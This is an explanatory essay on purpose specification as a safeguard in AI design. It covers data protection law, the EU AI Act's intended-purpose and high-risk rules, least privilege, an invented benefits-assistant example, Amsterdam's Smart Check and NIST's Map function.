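# Purpose Specification in AI System Design as a Safeguard against Security and Rights Harms

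## What purpose specification is and where it comes from

Purpose specification means writing down, before an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes into use, what the system is for, who will use it, on whom, and under what conditions, and then having someone review that statement. Laws on personal data and product safety require such statements in various forms, and security engineers rely on them to decide what a program may access.

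Purpose specification is meant to guard against security incidents and rights harms. In a security incident, someone compromises a system's data, behaviour or access, or turns the system against its owner or other people. A rights harm is damage to an interest that the law protects, such as privacy, equal treatment, liberty, social security or a fair hearing.

### Specification and limitation

Purpose specification is easy to confuse with purpose limitation, a rule of data protection law that requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. An example about a vegetable delivery business, from the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), shows the difference. The Working Party was then the European Union's advisory body on data protection.

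A customer orders a weekly box of organic vegetables from an online retailer and gives him her address and bank details. He uses them each week to take payment and deliver the box, which raises no difficulty. Later he wants to email her offers for dairy products, and to pass her contact details and purchase history to a business contact who has opened an organic butchery nearby. He must check whether each of these uses is lawful. Finally, without telling her, he installs off-the-shelf pricing software that detects whether a visitor has an Apple computer or a Windows PC and gives the Windows users bigger discounts. The Working Party gave this last step as an example of obvious incompatibility.

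Purpose limitation restricts what else the retailer may do with the details the customer gave to get vegetables, while purpose specification requires him to describe the software itself. Before installing the program, he would have had to write that it sets prices, acts on every visitor to the site and reads the type of computer they use, and that he will not tell them this. A reviewer could then have objected to any of these points. Purpose specification also makes sense for a program that handles no personal data, such as one that runs the cold store, where purpose limitation does not apply.

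### Data protection

The term comes from data protection, where it covers only the purposes for which an organisation collects personal data. The Working Party traced the idea to a 1973 Council of Europe resolution on private-sector data banks. Stored information had to be relevant to the purpose of storing it, and any other use needed authorisation. A 1974 resolution on public data banks was less strict, and let authorities change the purpose if a law explicitly allowed it, a competent body agreed, or someone amended the data bank's rules.

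In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first internationally agreed privacy principles, one of which it named "purpose specification". The current text, the OECD's *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (2013), keeps the eight basic principles of 1980. Under paragraph 9, an organisation must specify its purposes by the time it collects personal data. Later uses must serve those purposes or others "not incompatible" with them, and the organisation must specify the new purpose each time it changes. Paragraph 10 forbids disclosing or using the data for anything else without the person's consent or the authority of law. Under paragraph 11, which is also one of the 1980 principles, personal data should be protected by reasonable safeguards against risks such as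 loss and unauthorised access.

European law then strengthened the principle. The Council of Europe's Convention 108, a treaty opened for signature in 1981, applied it to both the private and public sectors. A 1995 EU directive added that purposes must be "explicit". The wording is now in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and has two parts.

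Under the first part, an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". A specified purpose is detailed enough for an outsider to tell which uses it covers. The Working Party thought that "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" would usually fail this test without more detail. An explicit purpose is expressed clearly enough that the organisation's staff, the regulator and the people concerned all understand it in the same way. A legitimate purpose must comply with all applicable law, including the law on employment, consumer protection and discrimination.

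Under the second part, the organisation must not later process the data in a way incompatible with the original purpose. A new purpose is therefore not automatically forbidden. The Working Party proposed judging it on four factors: how far it differs from the original purpose; the context of collection and what people could reasonably expect; how sensitive the data are and how the new use affects people; and what safeguards the organisation adds. On these factors, the retailer's dairy emails look easier to defend than the transfer to the butcher, which gives the customer's details to a business she has never dealt with.

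There is serious doubt about how much specifying a purpose achieves. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, argue that it is largely an exercise in skilled legal drafting. A video streaming company that gives its purpose as "improving user experience" does not meet the requirement. If it instead gives its purpose as providing personalised video recommendations, it very likely does, even though the processing is the same. In their view, the real constraint is compatible use, which prevents a shop that collected an address for billing from using it for location-based recommendations.

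The Working Party's answer to part of this was that regulators can look at the facts and reconstruct the purpose a company actually pursues, even if its lawyers have carefully worded the notice. But this requires someone to investigate, and Biega and Finck found virtually no means of checking whether published purposes match what companies do. Even on their own account, a written purpose is still useful, because judging whether a new use is compatible means comparing it with a purpose fixed at the start.

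The EU may soon loosen the comparison itself. The GDPR already treats scientific research as compatible with the data's original purpose, subject to safeguards. In a 2026 note, the Presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, suggested text clarifying that research needs no additional compatibility test. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, had objected to the European Commission's original proposal on this point, fearing that a wider definition of "scientific research" would let companies bring large-scale commercial AI development under the exception. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position would also let organisations develop and run AI systems on personal data without consent, on the ground of "legitimate interest". These changes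 are not yet law, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, gives February 2027 as the likely date for the European Parliament to settle its position.

### Product safety

Product safety law uses a stated purpose differently, to determine what a manufacturer has to test. No one can test a product for every use a buyer might find. A company that sells a thermometer for taking children's temperatures has to show that it is accurate at temperatures within a few degrees of 37°C, but not that it works in an oven. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device's "intended purpose" by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in the sales materials.

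The EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on AI systems, takes the term "intended purpose" and many related concepts from earlier product regulation. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists "safety component", "conformity assessment" and "CE marking" among the terms the Act defines, all of which are also used in regulating lifts and toys. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. The evidence for that intention is in the instructions for use, promotional and sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. Because sales materials count as well as instructions, a company gains little by stating a narrow purpose in the instructions and advertising a wider one. The intended purpose also helps determine how heavy the provider's legal duties are.

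A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, according to the definition that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. In the vegetable example, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. Under the AI Act the provider states the purpose, whereas in data protection the organisation that uses the data has to state it. The provider may never meet the people on whom the deployer uses the system.

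Product safety law also allows for buyers who do not follow instructions. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive already required manufacturers to consider misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour, such as reaching past a guard to clear a jam. The AI Act has a similar concept, reasonably foreseeable misuse, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. CEELM's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a plausible example. Suppose Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its general office assistant, and an employee uses it to screen CVs anyway. A provider that plans only for users who follow the rules would overlook this use.

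### Security engineering

Engineers came to the same idea from a more practical worry about how much damage a faulty or hijacked program can do. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for controlling access to stored information. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", where a privilege is a permission to read, change or run something. Saltzer had credited the suggestion to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in a 1973 informal working note, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*.

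In their airline example, each permission follows from a description of someone's job. A reservation agent can make or cancel a booking if he can supply the passenger's name. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for the flights she handles. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to a manager of the right rank.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave several reasons for the principle of least privilege. It limits the damage from an accident or error. It reduces the number of ways powerful programs can interact, which makes improper use less likely. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. If the designer of such a system forgets a rule, a legitimate user is refused access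 and complains. In a system that lists only what to forbid, a forgotten rule leaves access open, and no one may notice in normal use.

Security engineers need a stated purpose to apply the principle of least privilege, because they can't determine the least access a program needs until someone has said what its job is. In practice, programs tend to accumulate more access than their jobs require. When Saltzer looked for violations of the principle in Multics, an early multi-user operating system, most seemed to come from short-term programming convenience or from places where no other design principle gave guidance.

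### Security incidents and rights harms

Suppose the vegetable retailer now adds an AI assistant that can look up any order and issue refunds. A fraudster causes a security incident by wording a message so that the assistant gives him another customer's home address. In a separate rights harm, which involves no fraudster, the assistant refuses refunds more often to customers with foreign-sounding names because it learned that pattern from old records. Both depend on the same two design decisions, to let the assistant read customer records and act on them.

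This common root is the main reason to review both kinds of harm together. Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020) argue in *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* that an algorithm carries little or no risk of harm until someone connects it to databases or to tools such as cameras. This is broadly right but slightly too strong, since a model can retain personal data from its training, and Biega and Finck list the resources needed to remove such data among the unsolved problems. Both kinds of harm grow with the data a system holds, the other systems it can reach and the authority it has to act. A reviewer who knows the system's purpose can ask whether it needs all of that data, access and authority.

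These remedies can sometimes conflict, however. Removing data from a system leaves less for a thief to steal, but it can also make unequal treatment harder to detect. Biega and Finck point to studies in which removing sensitive attributes made it harder for companies to audit their products for fairness, and to others in which using less data reduced accuracy more for some groups of users than for others. If the retailer hides customers' names from the assistant and deletes them from the records, he may no longer be able to find out which customers it has been refusing.

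Security harms also differ from rights harms in that attackers adapt. A fraudster who fails with one message tries another. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that this makes security hard to prove, because the designer would have to show that he had anticipated every possible threat. A biased refund rule stays the same when someone examines it, so a reviewer with enough time and access to the outcomes can measure its bias.

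But a rights harm can occur without an attacker or a malfunction. In Saltzer and Schroeder's scheme, a violation is the unauthorised release, modification or denial of use of information, where "unauthorised" means against the wishes of whoever controls the information. The secret pricing software did what the retailer wished. It could have run with only the access its job required, so it would have passed a least-privilege check, because the fault was in the purpose itself. To catch that fault, a reviewer needs the data protection law requirement that the purpose be legitimate.

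## How a stated purpose is meant to prevent harm

A purpose statement prevents harm only if people act on it. Someone first writes down precisely what the system is for. Reviewers use this to work out how the system could hurt people or help an attacker. A person with authority over the project then changes the design or stops the work. Once the system is running, technical controls and supervisors keep it within the agreed limits. If anyone later wants to use it for something else, reviewers assess the new use.

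Each step depends on the one before. Reviewers learn little from a purpose statement that would fit almost any system, and engineers can't enforce a limit that nobody wrote down.

### What a purpose statement has to contain

Suppose a city plans to buy an AI assistant for its benefits office and gives the purpose as "improving the efficiency and integrity of benefit services". That purpose would fit both a program that sorts the post and one that scores every claimant for fraud and stops payments without anyone reading the file. A reviewer has nothing specific to object to, and a supervisor could never show that a colleague had gone beyond it.

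A better version would be "The assistant reads new applications for income support and recommends which ones a caseworker should check by hand." This wording clearly excludes stopping payments and screening people who already receive benefits. But it does not specify which data the assistant reads or who else may see its recommendations.

Published templates fill some of these gaps. *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language* (2022) adapts a form that software engineers use to describe how people interact with a program. The adapted form has fields for the intended purpose, the user, the "target persons", the areas of application and possible misuses. *AI Cards* (2024), a proposed format for documenting AI systems, distinguishes the people a system is meant to act on from others it happens to affect. When software monitors a student during an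 online exam, the student is an intended subject and anyone else in the room is an unintended one. Similarly, a benefit application contains details of partners, children and landlords who did not apply.

A purpose statement can constrain a system only if it covers the task, the users, the people affected, the data, who has authority over decisions, the conditions of use and the excluded uses. Exclusions should be listed even when the task is clear, because people interpret a task more broadly when it suits them. For example, a manager could argue that a fraud investigator is also "checking by hand", and explicitly excluding fraud investigation would rule out that interpretation.

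### The benefits assistant

Here is a full purpose statement for the city's assistant, which is an invented example.

| Element | Purpose statement |
|---|---|
| Task | The assistant reads new applications for income support and recommends which ones a caseworker should check by hand because information is missing or inconsistent. It gives a reason for each recommendation. It does not estimate whether an applicant is honest. |
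| Users | Trained caseworkers in the benefits office. Nobody else sees the recommendations, except the auditors who test the assistant. |
| People affected | Everyone who applies, and the partners, children, landlords and employers whose details appear in an application. |
| Data | Household members, address, housing costs, income and assets, taken from the application and its attachments, plus the dates and outcomes of earlier applications. No nationality, country of birth, sex, age, police records or social media. |
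| Authority over decisions | The assistant only recommends. A caseworker decides whether to check an application and whether to grant the benefit. Staff may not refuse or reduce a benefit because of a recommendation alone. |
| Conditions | New applications only. Caseworkers finish each recommended check within five working days. If they fall behind, the head of the benefits office switches the assistant off. |
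| Excluded uses | Fraud investigation, policing, immigration control, debt collection, judging caseworkers' performance and training other AI systems. |
| Changes | Any change to the task, users, people affected, data, authority, conditions or exclusions needs a new review before it takes effect. |

Many design choices follow from this statement. The assistant should receive only the listed data fields, but applicants attach documents such as passport copies, and a model that reads the whole scan also reads the holder's nationality and date of birth. The city therefore needs a separate step that extracts and passes on only the permitted fields. Since removing sensitive data can also hide unequal treatment, the auditors keep nationality and sex in a separate file and use them only to compare how often the assistant wrongly flags each group.

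The assistant's access rights can be equally narrow. It needs to read new applications and add a recommendation to each, but it doesn't need access to the payment system or the internet. An applicant who hid instructions in an attached letter might trick it into passing over his application, but he couldn't use it to approve a payment.

The city also has to log each recommendation, the reason for it and what the caseworker then decided. Without this log, nobody could tell whether caseworkers ever overrule the assistant. To ensure that caseworkers actually make the decision, the software requires them to record their own reasons for refusing a benefit. It also adds a random sample of unflagged applications to their list, so that the city can see what the assistant misses and staff are discouraged from treating everyone on the list as a suspect.

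The ban on policing calls for software with no export function and a named senior official who handles any police request, much as Saltzer and Schroeder's airline kept its passenger list away from reservation agents. A purpose statement can't override a court order, however, and an investigator might want the log. Deleting it sooner leaves less to hand over but also less for the auditors to examine. In the EU, the city could not give the police access just by rewriting its privacy notice. The Article 29 Working Party, in *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013), explained that neither a new privacy policy nor another government task makes an incompatible use of data lawful, though it was interpreting the directive that preceded the GDPR.

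Someone must also have the power to stop the system. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), suggests that government agencies record who approves the assessment, who can start or deactivate the system and who must step in to prevent harm. It advises spreading these roles among several officers where possible. It also tells agencies to revise their answers in the assessment when the data sources, functions or user groups change.

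### A real counterpart in Amsterdam

Amsterdam built a similar system called Smart Check. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the system used 15 data points on matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits to label each application for income support as worth investigating or not. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and someone from a different department made the final decision.

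The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, found that Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's criticism, but continued the experiment after the council called for it to end in March 2022.

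In a first test that May, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct this, and they largely corrected it by changing how much weight the model gave to different past cases. A live pilot followed from April to July 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, as the Pulitzer Center reports.

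Smart Check was unfair even though it had a clear task, a short list of data and a human making the final decision. Because its precise purpose specified which decision the model would influence and for whom, the team could at least measure wrongful flags and compare them with those of human caseworkers. But the system had already processed real applicants before the city stopped it. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

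### The arithmetic of the chain

The chain can be written as a product of conditional probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose reviewers foresee a harm that the system would cause without review with probability 0.7. If they do, someone with authority acts on the warning with probability 0.6. The resulting limit then works in operation with probability 0.8, and if it does, it still holds later with probability 0.75. These numbers are illustrative.

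0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.252

Of 100 such harms, reviewers foresee 70, managers act on 42, controls block about 34 at first, and about 25 stay blocked. The process prevents only about a quarter of the harms, even though each step succeeds more than half the time.

Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, the share of harm prevented can never exceed the probability of the least reliable step. If managers acted on only one warning in ten, the process would prevent at most 10% of the harm, however reliable the other steps were, and about 4% with the other figures unchanged. Improving the least reliable step also offers the largest possible gain. In the original example, perfect enforcement would raise the share of harm prevented from 0.25 to about 0.32, while acting on every warning would raise it to 0.42. To prevent half the harm with four equally reliable steps, each would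 have to work about 84% of the time.

There is some evidence that organisations do not reliably act on warnings. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, examined 91 cases from a public database of AI incidents in which an organisation had abandoned a system. In 85% of them, the organisation abandoned the system only after deploying it. That figure overstates the problem, because such databases mostly record systems that are already in use. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, most of whom described no set process for deciding whether to build a system.

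The survey suggests, though from a tiny sample, that organisations find it easier to cancel a project because it is failing than because it might hurt someone. Respondents reported 12 abandoned systems and five more that they thought their organisation should have abandoned. They cited development difficulties for 14 of these 17 systems and ethical concerns for only three. One respondent had warned about a model inventing information when it extracted details from leases, but the client wanted an AI solution first.

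The model treats all harms as equal, so a process that catches 25 minor harms looks better than one that catches the single harm that ruins people. Multiplying averages from different organisations can also give the wrong answer, because an organisation that ignores its reviewers probably neglects its logs too. In security, attackers who find one route closed look for another, so blocking a quarter of the routes may prevent much less than a quarter of the damage.

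On the other hand, the product leaves out unforeseen harm that a stated purpose prevents. If the benefits assistant can't reach the payment system, it can't alter payments, even through an attack no reviewer imagined. A team may also drop a bad idea while trying to describe it, before any reviewer sees it. The model also leaves out the drawbacks of reviewing, such as delays and useful systems that never get built.

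### NIST's Map function

The best-known procedure for the early steps comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Map is the one in which an organisation establishes what a system is for and what could go wrong. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) splits it into five categories:

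- **Map 1** covers context. The organisation documents the intended purposes, the users, the settings of use, the relevant laws and its own assumptions.
- **Map 2** covers the specific task, the limits of what the system knows, and how people will use and oversee its output.
- **Map 3** covers expected benefits and the costs of errors. The organisation also sets the scope of application and plans human oversight.
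- **Map 4** extends the exercise to components from other companies. For the city, this would include the model inside the assistant.
- **Map 5** covers the likelihood and size of each impact. Evidence can include past uses of similar systems, so the city would have to consider Smart Check.

An organisation should then know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision about designing, developing or deploying the system. NIST also expects it to repeat the exercise as the context, the system's capabilities and its effects change. One reason is that the people in charge of one part of a system often can't see the other parts, so later decisions can undo earlier good intentions.

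NIST's *Map* page, part of a companion guide, says that risks are easier to identify when a task is narrowly defined. It suggests that organisations document what a system is not for, review "off-label" uses (those outside its stated purpose), and check whether it has capabilities beyond those they planned. If mapping the risks is prohibitively difficult, they may consider a "no-go", a decision not to proceed. This is a sensible default, because otherwise a team could benefit from knowing little about its own system.

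Map works well for foreseeing harm, but it cannot make anyone act, because the framework is voluntary and organisations may skip categories. The framework is also under revision. According to NIST's page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That could affect the part of Map 1 on demographically diverse teams, but the parts on purpose and scope contain no such references.

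The US State Department's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (25 July 2024) applies the framework to human rights. The profile is non-binding and recommends that a system's purpose be "well-specified and finite". It also says an organisation should show that the system has a net benefit for that purpose and suits the task better than alternatives with fewer risks to human rights, including those without AI. By September 2025 the department had moved the profile to an archive that it no longer updates, so it is no longer current guidance.

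### Whether AI is needed at all

Comparing AI with the alternatives works best before anyone writes a purpose for the AI. In the Australian assessment, officials first describe the problem without mentioning AI or any other solution, then state the purpose of using AI and list the alternatives. *Statement 9* of the Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard requires agencies to justify the need for AI, and includes comparing the options on the same performance measures.

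The order matters because a purpose such as "use AI to find errors in applications" already rules out solutions that don't use AI. If the city instead writes that caseworkers miss errors and lack the time to check every application, it may think of a clearer form, a simple program that rejects blank fields, or more caseworkers. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) describes a toolkit with a similar sequence. Teams must justify using AI before they define its intended use, and "exit doors" let them abandon the AI solution if it fails to meet ethical standards or practical needs.

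Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, made this kind of comparison mathematical. They considered an agency that wants to find the people in greatest need but can screen only some of the population, and uses predictions to choose whom. It can find more of them by predicting better or by screening more people. The "prediction-access ratio" compares the two:

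ratio = gain from screening slightly more people ÷ gain from slightly better prediction

If the two improvements cost the same, a ratio above 1 favours more screening. If the ratio is 3, the agency should expand screening unless doing so costs more than three times as much as improving the predictions.

In their simplified model, the ratio is at least 1 when predictions explain 15% to 85% of the variation in people's outcomes and the agency screens no more people than it is trying to find. Better prediction helps most when the existing predictions are almost useless or almost perfect. The researchers found the same pattern in data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, and screening had an even greater advantage when the improvements were larger.

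However, the result assumes that screening someone unnecessarily does no harm. That is reasonable when an agency is offering help to jobseekers, but not when it is checking benefit claims. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center investigation, and investigations can delay payments that people badly need. The result would apply much better if the city's purpose were to find residents who are entitled to support but have never claimed it.

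The Participation Council also objected that Smart Check was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Suppose, for illustration, that a fraud detector catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 applications, it would flag 24 of the 30 fraudulent ones and 97 of the 970 honest ones, so about four in five flagged applicants would be honest. The benefits assistant would also flag some applications needlessly, but it looks for missing or inconsistent information, which a caseworker can often clear up with a phone call. Choosing that narrower purpose may spare applicants more harm than improving the fraud detector would.

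## How EU law ties a system's duties to its intended purpose

Under the EU AI Act, the wording of a system's purpose also determines which legal duties apply to it. The Act puts its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider gives it. If two companies sell the same software for different purposes, only one of them might have to meet those requirements.

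### Whose purpose counts

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, the provider defines the intended purpose, not the customer. If the city buys its benefits assistant from a software company, that company is the provider, and its manuals, advertisements and technical documents determine the system's classification. The city's own purpose statement doesn't change that classification, even if it is much more careful.

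According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider must assess the intended use of a system before selling it or putting it into service, and a system can be high-risk before anyone uses it. This timing suits a law meant to prevent harm, but it also means that the first classification rests on what the provider has written, since there are no customers yet whose behaviour could contradict it.

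### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses count, so most AI in these areas is not high-risk. The list includes sorting CVs, scoring exams, rating people's creditworthiness and evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits. The city's assistant probably falls under the last of these.

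Small differences in purpose can change whether a system is high-risk. In the European Commission's examples, a system that rates the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, while one that rates companies is not. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photo is only verifying her identity, which Annex III does not cover. If the gate also compares her face with a criminal database, it becomes a high-risk identification system, even though the camera and much of the software may be the same.

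Having a person make the final decision does not take a system off the list, because it does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot cite that oversight to avoid the category.

The product safety route now depends more explicitly on purpose than it did in 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the term "safety component". A component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify. But a component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever the provider says it is for.

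### What a high-risk provider has to do

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider first identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's intended use. It then estimates how serious the risks are, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and adds any discovered after the sale. It must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards against those it can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance and suited to the intended purpose.

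For the benefits assistant, foreseeable misuse would include a caseworker refusing everyone on the list without checking, or a manager using the log to rank staff. The company could require a written reason for each refusal and leave staff names out of reports. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. For example, the company can't do much if the city later halves the number of caseworkers.

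Several other duties also depend on the intended purpose. Under Article 10, the training data must be appropriate for that purpose and reflect the setting in which deployers will use the system. The technical documentation and the instructions for use must both describe the purpose, and the instructions must also warn of foreseeable misuse that could create risks. Article 15 requires accuracy and cybersecurity at a level appropriate to the purpose, including resistance to outsiders who try to alter the system's outputs. Deployers must follow the instructions, and some, including public bodies, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

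A vague purpose therefore weakens the duties on data and accuracy as well as the classification. If the company says only that its product "supports benefit services", nobody can tell whether its training data are appropriate or whether a 10% error rate is too high.

Misuse matters much less to the classification itself. Under Article 3(13), reasonably foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose, so it should not by itself make a system high-risk. This creates a difficulty when an employee screens CVs with a general office assistant. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for such misuse, but it does not apply if the assistant is not already high-risk.

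### The filter for minor tasks

Some software used in sensitive areas does very little. Article 6(3), often called the filter, lets a provider exempt a system from high-risk status even though its purpose is in Annex III. The system must be intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned documents to text
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a finished report
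- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files

The filter never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The rule also protects staff, as one of the European Commission's examples shows. A company uses a system to look for inconsistencies in its hiring decisions. This use might have qualified for the filter, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it remains high-risk.

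The table applies the draft guidelines to five versions of the city's system. The rows on incomplete forms and legal references closely follow examples in the draft, and the other rows extend the draft's reasoning.

| Stated purpose | Could the filter exempt it? |
|---|---|
| File applications by type of benefit | Yes. Putting documents into fixed categories is a narrow procedural task. |
| Find incomplete forms so that staff can return them to applicants | Yes, for the same reason. |
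| Show caseworkers the relevant law and internal guidance | Probably. General information helps the caseworker without evaluating the case. |
| Recommend which applications a caseworker should check | Probably not. A specific recommendation about a case goes beyond preparation. |
| Score applicants on how likely they are to commit fraud | No. Predicting someone's honesty is profiling. |

The city's assistant would therefore probably be high-risk, even though it uses a short list of data and a caseworker makes every decision. If the company limited it to finding blank fields, most of the duties would no longer apply and the system would be much less dangerous. This is a sensible incentive to narrow the system's purpose, provided that the company changes the software as well as the description.

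A provider can't avoid the duties by dividing a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. Under the draft, regulators should assess connected components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that act together through linked steps. A component can stay exempt only if it is separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

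### Whether self-assessment invites under-classification

The provider decides whether the filter applies. It must record the intended purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which condition it relies on and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. It must then register the system in a public EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can request this record, re-examine the classification under Article 80 and order the provider to comply. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties.

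Some providers are likely to classify their systems too low, because the company that makes the decision would also have to pay for compliance. An exemption removes the high-risk duties of both provider and deployer, leaving mainly the record and the registration. Words such as "narrow" and "preparatory" are also vague enough for providers to interpret in their own favor.

CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* summarises a related objection to the draft from the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a civil society group. The group wants the Commission to make clear that a system that materially influences decisions stays high-risk even if it appears to meet one of the four conditions. The draft is ambiguous on this point because the Commission would interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of whether the system influences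 the outcome, but it also rejects any separate assessment of risk once a condition is met. CDT Europe also thinks some of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can make a system exempt, when people may just accept what the software recommends.

However, providers who accept that their systems are high-risk also mostly assess their own compliance, so the filter is not unusual in relying on the provider. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to the European Union's 2026 regulation. If a regulator had to approve every program that files documents, it would also have fewer staff to investigate dangerous programs.

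A bigger weakness is that a provider can bypass the filter by wording its system's purpose so that the system never falls under Annex III. The provider then does not have to keep the record or make the public entry that using the filter requires, so this more aggressive interpretation is harder for a regulator to notice.

The 2026 regulation kept the registration requirement, and its preamble calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it removed from the public entry the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and the list of EU countries where the system is available. A city considering an exempt product can still look up the stated purpose and the exemption condition the provider claims, but it will have to ask the company for the reasons. National authorities can demand the full assessment.

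No one yet knows how often providers will misclassify their systems, because the classification rules do not apply until December 2027 and there is no enforcement record.

### Products sold for almost everything

A general office assistant may have no single purpose to classify. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in January 2025 that some providers of such systems had used their acceptable use policies to rule out high-risk uses and so reduce their legal exposure. The Commission's draft, published on 19 May 2026, would make that harder.

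Under paragraph 12, the European Commission looks at everything the provider publishes about a system, including contracts and usage policies. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will include those uses, especially where its capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A clause in the terms of service does not exclude a use that the provider's examples or marketing promote. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

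Suppose a company advertises a document assistant with a picture of a benefits officer and the slogan "faster decisions on every claim", but its terms of service forbid customers from using it to assess benefit claims. Under the draft, the assistant would be high-risk because the advertisement promotes the forbidden use. To avoid the duties that apply to high-risk systems, the company would have to drop the advertisement and repeat the exclusion in its manual, sales materials and technical documentation.

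This would affect many existing products. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many providers advertise their systems for recruitment, legal research or public sector decisions. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, takes the draft's more than 130 pages of examples as a sign that the Commission wants to apply the high-risk rules broadly (*Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act*, 2026).

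### The providers' objection

Software companies reply that a system can be capable of a use without being intended for it. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a September paper from the trade association for business software companies, argues that the draft guidelines replace the intended-purpose test with a "capability test". A general-purpose system has many possible uses, and no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk one. If all those uses counted as intended, nearly every general assistant would be high-risk, and the category would no longer distinguish dangerous uses from ordinary ones.

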